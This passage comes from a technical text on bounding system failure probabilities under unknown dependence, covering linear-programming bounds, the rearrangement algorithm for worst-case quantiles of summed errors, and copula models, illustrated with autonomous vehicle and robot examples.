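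For any three modules, write $q_{ij}$ for the overlap of modules $i$ and $j$. The failure probability is $S_1 - S_2 + S_3$, and the lower limit on the triple overlap $S_3$ is positive only if some module's two overlaps add up to more than its own marginal:

$$\max\Big(0,\; \max_i \Big[\sum_{j \neq i} q_{ij} - p_i\Big]\Big) \;\le\; S_3 \;\le\; \min\Big(1 - S_1 + S_2,\; \min_{i<j} q_{ij}\Big).$$

The same method works for systems that are not purely series, because only the sum being minimised or maximised changes. The vehicle with duplicated perception has sixteen patterns, and the program adds up the probabilities of those that make the vehicle fail. From the marginals alone, the interval is [0.01, 0.035], as before. If the makers also know that the two perception channels fail together on 60 missions in 10,000, the interval shrinks to [0.01, 0.021]. Its upper end is almost the same as the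 2.09% obtained earlier by assuming association, but it doesn't require that assumption.

The program can also take bounds and conditional probabilities as inputs. A lower bound on an overlap becomes an inequality constraint. If planning fails on 30% of perception's failures, the constraint is $P(F_1 \cap F_2) - 0.3\,P(F_1) = 0$, which is also linear. R-universe's *Probability bounds of logical expressions* describes an R package that calculates such intervals from equality or inequality constraints on conditional probabilities.

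### Where the closed-form bounds come from

Every linear program has a companion, called its dual, whose solutions are bounds on the original. For a series system, the dual amounts to a way of scoring missions. Give each module a weight $w_i$ and each pair a weight $w_{ij}$. A mission's score is the total weight of the modules that failed on it and the pairs that failed together. If every failed mission scores at least 1, the average score can't be lower than the system's failure probability. The average depends only on measured quantities, so

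$$P(F_1 \cup \dots \cup F_m) \;\le\; \sum_i w_i p_i + \sum_{i<j} w_{ij} q_{ij}.$$

Any weights that meet the condition give a valid upper bound, and the best weights give exactly the upper end of the identified interval (or a value above 1, if the upper end is 1). Lower bounds work the same way, except that every failed mission must score at most 1.

The earlier formulas are particular choices of weights. Boole's bound gives each module a weight of 1 and ignores the pairs. Hunter's also gives a weight of −1 to each pair in the tree, and $S_1 - S_2$ gives −1 to every pair. For the vehicle, the scores are:

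| Modules that fail | Hunter's upper bound | $S_1 - S_2$ (lower bound) |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 1 | 1 |
| Perception and planning | 1 | 1 |
| Perception and control | 1 | 1 |
| Planning and control | 2 | 1 |
| All three | 1 | 0 |

A bound is exact when every failed mission that occurs scores 1. For the vehicle, that happens at $t = 10$ with Hunter's bound and at $t = 0$ with the lower bound.

Boros's *Polynomially computable sharp probability bounds* shows that Hunter's bound is the best possible if no pair has a positive weight. With four or more modules, a positive weight can improve the bound. Suppose four modules each fail on 100 missions in 10,000. Modules 1 and 2 fail together on 20 missions, as do 2 and 3, 3 and 4, and 4 and 1. Modules 1 and 3 never fail together, and neither do 2 and 4. Any three modules include one of those last two pairs, so no three ever fail together, and the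 system fails on exactly 400 − 80 = 320 missions.

Hunter's bound is 340, because a tree on four modules has only three edges and so subtracts only three of the four overlaps. Subtracting all four is not valid in general, since a mission on which all four modules failed would score 4 − 4 = 0. Giving modules 1 and 3 a pair weight of +1 raises that score to 1. Their overlap is zero here, so the extra weight adds nothing and the bound is 320.

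### Too many patterns

The number of unknowns doubles with each added module, from 1,024 for ten modules to about a billion for thirty. Bhardwaj and colleagues solve programs for up to four modules in milliseconds, but they consider a fifty-stage pipeline too large to solve. The program is therefore easy to solve for a stack of perception, planning and control, but not for a fault tree with hundreds of components.

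One standard way to handle so many unknowns is to start with a few patterns and add others only when they would improve the answer. But Boros notes that finding the next pattern to add is NP-hard, even if the inputs are only marginals and overlaps. No known algorithm solves every case of an NP-hard problem in time that grows only polynomially with its size.

Some sets of figures don't fit any joint distribution. If 90 of planning's 100 failures coincide with perception failures and 40 with control failures, at least 30 must coincide with both. Perception and control must therefore fail together on at least 30 missions, so a reported figure of 10 would contradict the other two overlaps. Such conflicts can arise when the overlaps come from different tests, because of sampling error or a different mix of roads.

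With three modules, the conflict is visible in the formula above, because the lower limit on $S_3$ exceeds the upper one. For larger systems, checking whether a set of marginals and overlaps is consistent is NP-complete, a result that Ramachandra and Natarajan credit to Pitowsky (1991). This means the problem is NP-hard, but a "yes" answer has a proof that is quick to check. That proof is a joint distribution that fits the figures, and it needs at most one more pattern than there are measurements.

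Figures from the same set of missions are always consistent, because the observed frequencies are a joint distribution. Kaski and colleagues prove that finding either end of the interval is NP-hard even when the figures are consistent in this way. For the lower end, they treat each node of an $n$-node graph as a module that fails on a fraction $1/n$ of missions. Modules joined by an edge never fail together. Minimising the system's failure probability means packing the module failures into as few missions as possible. This is equivalent to a version of graph colouring, in which nodes joined by an edge can't share a colour.

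For example, take five modules in a ring, each failing on 20% of missions and never on the same mission as a neighbour. At most two can fail at once, so the system fails on at least 50% of missions. This bound is easy to find for five modules, but the general colouring problem is NP-hard. NP-hardness concerns the worst case for large systems, so it doesn't affect a program with eight or sixteen unknowns.

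### Smaller programs that discard some detail

András Prékopa proposed a much smaller program in 1988. Its unknowns are the probabilities $y_j$ that exactly $j$ modules fail, so there are $m+1$ of them instead of $2^m$. Its inputs are the sums $S_1, S_2, \dots$ rather than the individual overlaps:

$$\sum_{j=0}^{m} \binom{j}{k}\, y_j = S_k \quad \text{for each known } S_k, \qquad y_j \ge 0, \qquad S_0 = 1.$$

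The binomial coefficient counts the groups of $k$ modules that all fail on a mission with $j$ failures. With only $S_1$ and $S_2$, the minimum is Dawson and Sankoff's bound and the maximum is the smaller of 1 and $S_1 - 2S_2/m$. Prékopa's *Sharp Bounds on Probabilities Using Linear Programming* extends the method to the probability that exactly $r$ or at least $r$ events occur, which covers majority voting.

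For the vehicle, this program gives [0.026, 0.029] instead of [0.026, 0.027]. It uses the total of the overlaps, 90 missions, but not how they are divided, so it allows all three modules to fail together on 30 missions. That is impossible because planning and control fail together on only 10. The loss of precision can be larger. In Platz's earlier example with ten events, $S_1 - 2S_2/m$ is 1.14, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1, while Hunter's bound was 0.918.

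Prékopa and Gao's program is a compromise that uses each module's marginal, its total overlap with the other modules, and the corresponding total for groups of three. *On Bounding the Union Probability Using Partial Weighted Information* (Yang, Alajaji and Takahara, 2016) compares the program's lower bound with others on eight small systems. In a four-event system with a true union probability of 0.535, Prékopa and Gao's bound was 0.528, while the best possible bound without the information on groups of three was 0.509.

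But in a six-event system with a true probability of 0.789, Prékopa and Gao's bound was 0.744, compared with 0.749 for the other method. Extra measurements therefore don't guarantee a tighter bound if the method doesn't make full use of them. In the full program, adding a measurement can never widen the interval.

### A guarantee from test data

So far the measured probabilities have been treated as exact. Bhardwaj and colleagues turn the program into a statistical guarantee that allows for sampling error. They work with success probabilities: how often each module succeeds, how often each pair succeeds together, and so on. Their method has three steps:

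1. Calculate an exact binomial confidence interval for each measured probability, dividing a total error allowance of 5% equally among the intervals.
2. Replace each equality in the linear program with the two ends of its interval.
3. Minimise the probability that all the modules succeed.

By the union bound, all the intervals are correct at once with probability at least 95%. In that case the true joint distribution is one of the candidates in the search, so the minimum can't exceed the true success probability. This argument holds for any dependence between the modules' failures, provided the missions are independent draws from the same conditions.

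Bhardwaj and colleagues tested the method on four AI agents that ran the same model on 717 missions. All four agents succeeded on 53.28% of the missions. The results were:

| Success rates supplied | Interval if the rates were exact | Guaranteed success probability |
|---|---|---|
| Single agents and pairs (10 rates) | 0.5077 to 0.5565 | 0.2455 |
| Single agents, pairs and triples (14 rates) | 0.5272 to 0.5342 | 0.4116 |

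Adding the triples narrowed the interval by 85.7% before accounting for sampling error. With sampling error included, as in the last column, the triples raised the guarantee by 16.6 percentage points without any new missions.

Most of the gap between the guarantees and the observed rate comes from sampling error rather than unknown dependence. With exact rates, even the pairs alone would guarantee 0.5077. Sampling error has such a large effect because the program can set every rate at once to whichever end of its interval is worst for the system.

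Supplying more rates also widens each interval, because the same 5% allowance must cover more of them. An extra rate could therefore lower the guarantee. To prevent this, Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest dividing the allowance in advance among all the rates that might be used. With 14 shares set aside, the guarantee from singles and pairs falls slightly, from 0.2455 to 0.2357, but adding the triples then cannot lower it.

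They also checked how much the guarantee relies on the missions being independent. If the 717 missions carried only as much information as 478 independent ones, the guarantee would fall from 0.4116 to 0.3847. They found much weaker dependence than that between successive missions.

### When to test the whole system instead

All four agents succeeded on 382 of the 717 missions. A binomial confidence limit on that count gives a lower bound of about 0.50 on the success probability, compared with 0.41 from the linear program. As in Li's audits, counting directly gives a higher bound because it needs only one confidence limit.

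So the linear program, like Li's certificate, is for systems that nobody can run as a whole. That limits the value of the triples in this example, because anyone who can run every group of three agents on the same missions can often run all four together.

A direct test also has to run the whole system end to end. If engineers test planning on correct maps and perception on recorded images, they can match the results mission by mission, but they won't see how planning behaves when it receives perception's errors. Software can't detect this problem because the resulting table of passes and failures could look just like one from an end-to-end test. Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore make the linear program the default in their software and use the direct count only if someone states that the whole system was run. A wrong statement can make the guarantee false, while leaving the statement out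 only makes the guarantee weaker than necessary.

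## Errors that add up and the rearrangement algorithm

A system can fail even when every module meets its contract, because small errors can add up to a large one. Suppose a car's distance from its intended path is the sum of a localisation error in estimating the car's position and a control error in following the planned path. If the limit is 40 cm, errors of 25 cm and 15 cm, each unremarkable alone, are enough to take the car out of its lane. The calculation therefore starts from the full distribution of each error, since there are no module failures to count.

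Write $S = X_1 + \dots + X_m$ for the sum of the errors. The system fails if $S$ reaches a limit $s$. The 95% quantile of $S$ is the value that $S$ stays at or below on 95% of missions. For a general level α,

$$q_\alpha(S) = \inf\{x : P(S \le x) \ge \alpha\}.$$

Banks call this quantile value-at-risk when $S$ is their total loss. Regulators use it to decide how much capital a bank must hold, so most of the methods below come from finance. The question is how high the quantile can be across all the ways the errors might depend on each other. If the highest possible 95% quantile is below the limit, the system fails on at most 5% of missions, however the errors depend on each other.

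### Moving together is not the worst case

If two errors are each uniform on [0, 1] and comonotone, they are equal on every mission, so their sum is $S = 2X_1$. Since $X_1$ is at most 0.95 on 95% of missions, the 95% quantile of the sum is 1.90.

If all that matters is how many missions reach the limit, another arrangement can be worse than the comonotone one. On the worst 5% of missions, the comonotone sum runs from 1.90 to 2.00, but any excess over the limit doesn't change the count. The worse arrangement pairs the largest values of one error with slightly smaller values of the other. Whenever $X_1$ is at least 0.95, let $X_2 = 1.95 - X_1$, which also runs over [0.95, 1]. The sum is then exactly 1.95 on those 5% of missions.

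No dependence can do worse. If the sum exceeds 1.95, at least one error exceeds 0.975. Each error does so on 2.5% of missions, so by the union bound the sum exceeds 1.95 on at most 5%. The worst 95% quantile is therefore 1.95. (Strictly, the quantile can come as close to 1.95 as we like without equalling it.)

The gap between 1.90 and 1.95 is more significant when measured in failures. With a limit of 1.95, the system fails on about 12 missions in 10,000 if the errors are independent, 250 if they are comonotone and 500 in the worst case.

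Averaging the readings of two sensors in a car can raise the 95% quantile of the error. If each sensor's error is uniform between 0 and 1, its 95% quantile is 0.95, but the quantile of the average can be as high as 0.975, half the worst-case value of 1.95 for the sum. *Portfolio Diversification and Concentration under Dependence Uncertainty* (2026) finds the same pattern for investments. When the assets have identical distributions and nothing is known about their dependence, an equally weighted portfolio has the highest worst-case risk, and putting everything into one asset has the lowest. Averaging usually helps in practice, but knowing each sensor's error distribution separately isn't enough to prove that it will.

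### The exact answer for two errors

The argument for uniform errors works for any two distributions. Divide the limit $s$ into a share $x$ for the first error and $s - x$ for the second. The sum can reach $s$ only if at least one error reaches its share. Every division therefore gives an upper bound on the failure probability, and the best division gives the exact worst case:

$$\max P(X_1 + X_2 \ge s) \;=\; \min\Big(1,\; \inf_x \big[P(X_1 \ge x) + P(X_2 \ge s - x)\big]\Big).$$

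The maximum is over all dependence structures. Makarov and Rüschendorf independently published this result in 1982, in answer to a question from Kolmogorov.

The shares are tolerances like those a contract might specify. If localisation error must stay within $x$ and control error within $s - x$, the union bound on the two contract violations is the bound in brackets. So when nothing is known about dependence, bounding the contract violations of two modules with well-chosen tolerances gives as tight a bound as analysing the sum directly.

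Under the worst dependence, the errors rise together below a cut-off. Above it, one falls as the other rises, which keeps the sum at or above the limit. Zhang and Richardson (2024), in *Bounds on the Distribution of a Sum of Two Random Variables*, clear up a long-standing confusion about whether any dependence attains the bound. Some dependence always attains it if reaching the limit counts as failure. If the sum has to exceed the limit, it may only be possible to get arbitrarily close to the bound. For example, two uniform errors can add up to 1 on every mission, but they can't exceed 1 on every mission, because their sum averages 1.

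For normally distributed errors, Schneider (2011), in *Explicit Bounds for the Distribution Function of the Sum*, works out the formula explicitly. If both errors have mean zero and the same standard deviation σ, the best division is an even one, and the worst failure probability is

$$2\left(1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{s}{2\sigma}\right)\right),$$

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. This is exactly twice the comonotone probability. With σ = 10 cm and the 40 cm lane limit, counting departures to one side only, the car fails on 0.23% of missions if the errors are independent, 2.3% if they are comonotone and 4.6% in the worst case.

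The worst cases for different limits can't all happen at once. Suppose that for two uniform errors, a sum of 1 triggers a warning and a sum of 1.5 is a failure. Taken alone, the warning could occur on every mission, and the failure on half of them. But a sum of 1 requires at least one error of 0.5 or more, and a sum of 1.5 requires two. Missions average one error of 0.5 or more, so the two probabilities add up to at most 1. So if half the missions fail, none of the others can trigger a warning.

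*Sums of two dependent uniform random variables* (Chaudhary and Khandelwal, 2026) proves that inequalities of this kind, with any number of limits, describe exactly which distributions the sum can have. A designer who combined the worst cases found separately for several limits would be planning for a system that can't exist.

### Three or more errors

With three errors, dividing up the limit still gives a valid bound but no longer the tightest one. For three uniform errors, dividing it evenly gives a bound of 3 × 0.98333 = 2.95 on the 95% quantile of the sum, while the true worst value is 2.925. If the sum is at least $s$ on 5% of missions, its average on those missions is also at least $s$. Each error averages at most 0.975 on any 5% of missions, because that is the average of its largest 5%, so $s$ can't exceed 3 × 0.975 = 2.925.

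The two arguments are special cases of a bound from Blanchet and colleagues. Divide the tail probability $1 - \alpha$ into parts $\beta_0, \beta_1, \dots, \beta_m$. Then

$$q_\alpha(S) \;\le\; \sum_{i=1}^m \Big(\text{average of } X_i \text{ between its quantiles at } 1-\beta_i-\beta_0 \text{ and } 1-\beta_i\Big).$$

To see why, we take the missions where the sum is at least $s$, which make up a share $1-\alpha$ of the total, and remove those where any error $i$ is in the largest share $\beta_i$ of its own values. This leaves at least a share $\beta_0$ of all missions. On these, each error is at most its quantile at $1-\beta_i$, so its average can't exceed the average of the slice just below that quantile. The sum is still at least $s$ on every remaining mission, so $s$ is at most the total of those slice averages. Shrinking $\beta_0$ towards zero gives the division of the limit, and setting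 the other parts to zero gives the average of the whole tail.

According to *Extended Convolution Bounds on the Fréchet Problem* (Liu, Liu and Teng, 2025), the best choice of parts gives the exact worst case if every error's density decreases beyond its α-quantile. Normal, exponential and most other common distributions meet this condition. The paper also gives a different bound that is exact when the densities increase.

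For three normal errors, each with a standard deviation of 10 cm, the results are:

| Dependence | 95% quantile of the sum | Failures per 10,000 with a limit of 61.4 cm |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 28.5 cm | 2 |
| Comonotone | 49.3 cm | 203 |
| Worst case | 61.4 cm | 500 |

Adding the tail averages gives 61.9 cm and dividing the limit evenly gives 63.8 cm, so both simple bounds are within 4% of the worst case. The worst case is much further from the result under independence than from either bound.

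### The rearrangement algorithm

When the errors have different or irregular distributions, an analyst can search for the worst dependence numerically. Puccetti and Rüschendorf proposed the rearrangement algorithm for this in 2012, and in 2013 they and Embrechts applied it to value-at-risk.

The algorithm uses only the largest 5% of each error, because the worst arrangement puts all of these on the same missions. It cuts each of these tails into $N$ equally likely slices and writes one value per slice in a column, with one column per error. Each row represents a group of missions, and its sum is the total error on them. Reordering a column changes the dependence between errors but not the error's own distribution. The algorithm reorders the columns to make the smallest row sum as large as possible, since the total error is at least that large on all the missions in the table.

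The algorithm reorders one column at a time, putting its largest value in the row where the other columns have the smallest sum, its second largest where they have the second smallest, and so on. It cycles through the columns until the smallest row sum stops increasing.

Suppose three errors each have tail values of 10, 11, 13 and 18 cm. With 10,000 missions, each row stands for 125. Starting from the comonotone arrangement, the algorithm takes three steps:

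| Row | Start | Column 1 reordered | Column 2 reordered | Column 3 reordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | 18 + 10 + 10 = 38 | 18 + 10 + 10 = 38 | 18 + 10 + 11 = 39 |
| 2 | 11 + 11 + 11 = 33 | 13 + 11 + 11 = 35 | 13 + 13 + 11 = 37 | 13 + 13 + 13 = 39 |
| 3 | 13 + 13 + 13 = 39 | 11 + 13 + 13 = 37 | 11 + 18 + 13 = 42 | 11 + 18 + 10 = 39 |
| 4 | 18 + 18 + 18 = 54 | 10 + 18 + 18 = 46 | 10 + 11 + 18 = 39 | 10 + 11 + 18 = 39 |
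| Smallest sum | 30 | 35 | 37 | 39 |

In the second step, the other two columns add up to 24 in both middle rows, so 13 and 18 could go in either order. The final answer is the best possible because the four rows total 156, so the smallest row sum can't exceed 39. With a limit of 39 cm, the system fails on 250 missions in 10,000 if the errors are comonotone and on 500 in this arrangement.

Opposite ordering works because it never increases the variance of the row sums, and for a fixed total, more even sums tend to have a larger minimum. But the algorithm can get stuck. If all three columns contain the values 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the algorithm again starts from the comonotone arrangement, the first step reverses column 1 and gives row sums of 6, 7, 8 and 9. Columns 1 and 2 now add up to 5 in every row, as do columns 1 and 3, so no further reordering is needed and the algorithm stops with a smallest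 sum of 6. The rows (1, 3, 4), (2, 4, 1), (3, 2, 2) and (4, 1, 3) would be better, because their sums are 8, 7, 7 and 8, with a minimum of 7.

In *Improved Algorithms for Computing Worst Value-at-Risk*, Hofert, Memartoluie and colleagues (2015) note that the standard algorithm shuffles each column at the start to make such outcomes less likely. The algorithm is still not guaranteed to find the optimum. They cite Haus for a counterexample and for a proof that deciding whether a table can be rearranged to have equal row sums is NP-complete. Trying every arrangement is infeasible even for small tables, since a table of ten errors with 20 slices each has about 10¹⁶⁵ arrangements.

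The standard algorithm runs on two tables, one with every value rounded down to the bottom of its slice and the other with every value rounded up to the top. Any arrangement of the rounded-down table is a dependence that could occur, so its smallest row sum is a proven lower bound on the worst quantile. The result from the rounded-up table is an upper bound only if the algorithm has found the best arrangement. Otherwise it can be too low, and a safety case that relied on it would understate the worst case. The averaging bound above doesn't have this problem, so it makes sense to report it alongside the proven lower bound. If the two are close, they confine the worst quantile to a narrow range.

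Hofert and colleagues also criticise the original algorithm for leaving its settings to the user. Its stopping rule used an absolute tolerance, which one published example set at about 0.000004% of the answer, and this wasted computing time. Their adaptive version starts with 256 slices by default and keeps doubling the number, up to about 500,000, until both tables' results have stopped improving and agree to within 1%.

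In tests on 20 and 100 losses with heavy-tailed distributions, the algorithm typically needed fewer than ten reorderings per column. In an application to Swiss share prices, when the stopping rule was too loose, the two tables' results could be close before either had settled. Agreement between the tables shows that the slices are fine enough, but it doesn't show that the algorithm has found the worst arrangement.

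Errors don't always combine by addition. For example, a car's stopping distance depends partly on the product of its speed and its reaction time. *On Majorization in Dependence Modeling* (Preischl, 2017) extends the theory behind the algorithm to some non-linear combinations. *The upper copula capacity* (2026) states, for any function of the errors, the problem of finding the dependence that makes failure most probable. It notes that most existing results are for weighted sums.

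### What extra information is worth

Engineers often know something about the total error, such as its variance from a few hundred test drives. If $S$ has mean μ and standard deviation $\sigma_S$, a one-sided version of Chebyshev's inequality gives

$$q_\alpha(S) \;\le\; \mu + \sigma_S\sqrt{\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}},$$

which is μ + 4.36 $\sigma_S$ at 95%. The value of this depends on the number of errors. For twenty normal errors with mean zero and a standard deviation of 1 cm each, the tail averages add up to 41 cm. If test drives show that the variance of the total is what uncorrelated errors would give, the limit falls to 19.5 cm. (Full independence would give 7.4 cm.) For two such errors, the variance bound is 6.2 cm, worse than the 3.9 cm that the separate distributions already guarantee.

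The variance bound is exact only if the total takes just two values, which the separate distributions may not allow. Bernard and McLeish (2015), in *Algorithms for Finding Copulas Minimizing Convex Functions of Sums*, give an improved rearrangement algorithm that helps find arrangements close to this extreme.

Knowing a common factor can also help, but only if the large errors occur under different values of that factor. Suppose half of all missions are at night. The camera error is uniform on [0, 0.5] by day and on [0.5, 1] at night, and the lidar error is the reverse. Each error is uniform on [0, 1] overall. Knowing whether a mission is at night lowers the largest possible 95% quantile of their sum from 1.95 to 1.475. If both errors follow the camera's pattern, this bound stays at 1.95, because the largest 5% of each error occurs at night.

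At very high quantiles, even detailed information about dependence may not help. *Hidden Dependence and Aggregate Tail Risk* (De Vecchi, Nendel and Vanduffel, 2026) studies a portfolio of 500 equal loans that each default with probability 1%. Under a standard model with mild correlation between borrowers, the 99.9% quantile is 41 defaults. The paper then allows any model about as close to this one as a slightly heavier-tailed alternative that would be hard to tell apart from it in data. In one such model, all 500 borrowers default together with probability 0.15%, so the 99.9% quantile is 500 defaults, the same as the worst case when nothing is known about dependence.

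The same arithmetic applies to 500 components that each fail on 1% of missions. Suppose they are independent except for a rare event that disables all of them on one mission in 1,000. That event raises the correlation between any two components from 0 to only about 0.1, according to a formula from De Vecchi and colleagues. The event hardly affects the 95% quantile, but determines the outcome at the one-in-a-thousand level. So a dependence model fitted to ordinary missions is more useful for a 5% failure target than for a very small one.

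### A robust interval for a robot

In Baral's simulated robot, described earlier, errors add up because the robot predicts an obstacle's path by adding the estimated position to three times the estimated velocity. The position error has a standard deviation of 0.30 m, and the velocity error has a standard deviation of 0.20 m/s, which contributes 0.60 m over three seconds. The combined error has a standard deviation of 0.67 m if the two errors are independent, 0.88 m if their correlation is +0.9, and 0.35 m if it is −0.9. The intervals that assumed independence were therefore too narrow at +0.9 and too wide at −0.9.

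Baral also tested a robust interval for use when the correlation is unknown. It simply adds the standard deviations, 0.30 + 0.60 = 0.90 m, which is their combined value at a correlation of +1. In the crossing task, the robot moved only if it put the risk of collision below 5%, and otherwise stopped and replanned. The results were:

| Correlation | Collisions per 10,000, true correlation known | Collisions per 10,000, robust | Average stopping steps, true correlation known | Average stopping steps, robust |
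|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.9 | 164.0 | 0.0 | 6.74 | 14.33 |
| 0 | 25.7 | 2.3 | 12.02 | 15.00 |
| +0.9 | 8.7 | 7.3 | 14.92 | 15.16 |

At a correlation of +0.9, the robust robot behaved much like one given the correlation. At −0.9, it stopped for more than twice as long as its risk limit required. Measuring the dependence would avoid this extra stopping time, and didn't take much data. With 250 joint samples, the estimated interval's coverage was within two percentage points of 95% in over 92% of repeated trials.

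However, the robust interval is not robust to every kind of dependence. It uses the sum of the two errors' standard deviations, which by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality is never less than the standard deviation of the combined error. The interval extends 1.96 times that sum, or 1.76 m, to either side of the prediction. The factor 1.96 is right only if the combined error is normal. The sum of two normal errors may not be normal unless they are jointly normal, as they were in all of Baral's simulations.

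Makarov's formula gives the worst case for two normal errors under any dependence. With the division of 1.76 m between them that gives the tightest bound, the combined error can reach 1.76 m on 4.7% of occasions. It can also reach −1.76 m equally often, because the arrangements of the two tails don't interfere with each other. The coverage of the nominal 95% interval can therefore fall to 90.6%. Guaranteeing 95% coverage requires an interval of 1.99 m on either side, which is 13% wider. This modest widening removes the need to assume joint normality, but it makes the robot even more cautious.

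This repair still relies on each error being normal. If only the standard deviations are known, Chebyshev's inequality guarantees only 74% coverage for the 1.76 m interval. *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk in Marginal Problems via Optimal Transport* (2023) covers cases in between by extending Makarov's bounds to allow each error's distribution to differ from the assumed one by a limited amount.

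## Copulas: fitting a dependence model and getting it wrong

A copula model gives a single figure for the system failure probability, whereas bounds give a range. Suppose the two perception channels fail together on 60 missions in 10,000. The linear program then gives a failure probability between 1% and 2.1% for the vehicle with duplicated perception, while a standard copula model gives 1.66%. The extra precision comes from an assumption about how failures occur together, only part of which can be tested with pass-or-fail data.

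### Sklar's theorem and latent scores

A copula is the joint distribution function of several quantities that are each uniform between 0 and 1. Abe Sklar proved in 1959 that every joint distribution combines its marginals with a copula $C$:

$$P(X_1 \le x_1, \dots, X_m \le x_m) = C\big(F_1(x_1), \dots, F_m(x_m)\big).$$

Here $F_i(x)$ is the probability that $X_i$ is at most $x$. The marginals $F_i$ describe each quantity alone, and $C$ describes all the dependence between them. An engineer can therefore estimate the marginals from separate tests and choose the copula afterwards. If the marginals are continuous, a given joint distribution has only one copula.

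Module failures are yes-or-no events, so the model gives each module a latent score for how badly it did on a mission. The module fails if its score crosses a threshold, and the copula ties the scores together. The score may be something measurable, such as a position error in metres, or it may exist only in the model. Let $U_i = F_i(X_i)$ be the score's rank on a scale from 0 to 1. A channel that fails on 2% of missions fails when $U_i > 0.98$. For two modules with thresholds $u$ and $v$ on this scale,

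$$P(\text{both fail}) = 1 - u - v + C(u, v).$$

To match an overlap of 0.006 between the two channels, the copula must have $C(0.98, 0.98) = 0.966$.

Every copula for two quantities lies between the Fréchet–Hoeffding limits, $\max(0, u+v-1) \le C(u,v) \le \min(u,v)$. At $u = v = 0.98$, these limits allow any overlap from 0 to 0.02, which is also the Fréchet range for the redundant pair. The upper limit is the comonotone case.

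Analysts usually pick a copula from a few standard families:

- Gaussian: the dependence of a multivariate normal distribution, with one correlation for each pair.
- t: similar, with an extra parameter that makes joint extremes more common.
- Clayton: dependence that is strongest among low scores.
- Gumbel: dependence that is strongest among high scores.
- Vine: a copula for many quantities, assembled from copulas for two at a time, some of them conditional on other quantities.

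### A one-factor Gaussian calculation

The one-factor Gaussian copula assumes that a single hidden difficulty, $Z$, affects every module. Module $i$ has the score

$$X_i = \lambda Z + \sqrt{1-\lambda^2}\,\varepsilon_i,$$

where $Z$ and the $\varepsilon_i$ are independent standard normal variables. The loading $\lambda$ sets how much the shared difficulty matters, and any two scores have correlation $\lambda^2$. The calculation for the vehicle takes four steps.

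1. Turn each marginal into a threshold $t_i$. A standard normal score exceeds 2.054 on 2% of missions, 2.326 on 1% and 2.576 on 0.5%.
2. Choose the loading. The two perception channels fail together on 60 missions in 10,000 if their scores have a correlation of 0.685, so $\lambda \approx 0.83$. (The failures themselves have a correlation of only 0.29.) Suppose there are no other joint data, and the engineers use the same loading for planning and control.
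3. Work out each module's failure probability on missions of a given difficulty $z$, which is
$$p_i(z) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\lambda z - t_i}{\sqrt{1-\lambda^2}}\right).$$
4. At a fixed difficulty the modules fail independently, so multiply as usual, then average over $z$ with the normal density $\varphi$. For the series system,
$$P(\text{system fails}) = 1 - \int \prod_i \big(1 - p_i(z)\big)\,\varphi(z)\,dz.$$

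With duplicated perception, the factor $1 - p_1(z)$ becomes $1 - p_1(z)^2$. The results are:

| Difficulty $z$ | Perception channel fails | Planning fails | Control fails | Three-module vehicle fails | Vehicle with duplicated perception fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 0.002% | 0.0002% | 0.01% | 0.002% |
| 1 | 1.4% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 1.9% | 0.5% |
| 2 | 24% | 12% | 5% | 36% | 21% |
| 3 | 78% | 61% | 43% | 95% | 91% |
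| Average over all missions | 2% | 1% | 0.5% | 2.84% | 1.66% |

About half of the three-module vehicle's failures come from the 2.3% of missions with a difficulty above 2. A second perception channel helps little on the hardest of those missions. Assuming independence would have given the vehicle a failure probability of 3.465% with one channel and 1.53% with two.

The model also predicts that perception and planning fail together on 38 missions in 10,000, perception and control on 23, and planning and control on 16. Nobody measured these overlaps in this scenario, but in the earlier example the makers did, and found 60, 20 and 10. With those overlaps, the linear program gave between 260 and 270 failed missions for the three-module vehicle, so the copula's 284 is impossible.

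The model can match all three overlaps if each module has its own loading: 0.98 for perception, 0.85 for planning and 0.66 for control. All three modules then fail together on about 9 missions, and the vehicle fails on 269. With the overlaps fixed, the choice of copula can change the number of vehicle failures by at most 10 missions in 10,000, so here the model adds almost no information beyond the bounds.

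### What failure data can identify

For two modules, a table of passes and failures determines the copula at only one point. The modules' individual failure rates are the point's coordinates, and the rate at which both fail is the copula's value there. Any copula family that can reach that value fits the table perfectly, and all such families give the same failure probability for the pair, whether the modules are in series or redundant.

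They disagree as soon as the thresholds move. Suppose the engineers relax the tolerance on each channel's position error so that each fails on 0.1% of missions instead of 2%. The three families below all match the original overlap of 60 in 10,000:

| Family | Joint failures per 10,000, each channel failing on 2% | Joint failures per million, each channel failing on 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Clayton | 60 | 20 |
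| Gaussian | 60 | 150 |
| Gumbel | 60 | 290 |

Assuming independence would give one per million. The copula families differ in their tail dependence, which became notorious in the 2008 credit crisis. If the engineers had logged the size of each error as well as whether it broke the contract, they could have used the data to favour one family over another, at least over the range of errors that occurred.

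With three or more modules, the choice of copula family matters even at the measured thresholds. In the car that brakes when two of its three sensors agree, each sensor misses an obstacle on 200 missions in 10,000, and each pair misses together on 60. The car therefore fails to brake on between 60 and 180 missions, by the same count as before. The one-factor Gaussian copula gives 119, but any other number in that range fits the pair data equally well.

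Genest and Neslehova (2007), in *A Primer on Copulas for Count Data*, set out how little discrete data reveal about a copula. For two yes-or-no variables, they give the range of Kendall's tau across all the copulas that fit. Kendall's tau compares two missions drawn at random. It is the probability that both modules' scores are worse on the same mission, minus the probability that one module's score is worse on one mission and the other module's on the other. If $r$ is the probability that both modules work and $s$ the probability that both fail,

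$$4rs - 1 \;\le\; \tau \;\le\; 1 - 4\,P(\text{only the first fails})\,P(\text{only the second fails}).$$

The lower limit comes from pairs of missions that must agree in order because both modules worked on one mission and both failed on the other. Such pairs have probability $2rs$, and a copula can make all other pairs disagree.

For the two perception channels, the range is −0.977 to 0.999, so the scores could be related in almost any way, from nearly opposite to nearly identical, and still produce exactly the observed failures. Genest and Neslehova show that the range is always at least 1 wide for yes-or-no variables. They also give an example in which two fair coin flips are independent even though the copula behind them is an equal mixture of perfect positive and perfect negative dependence.

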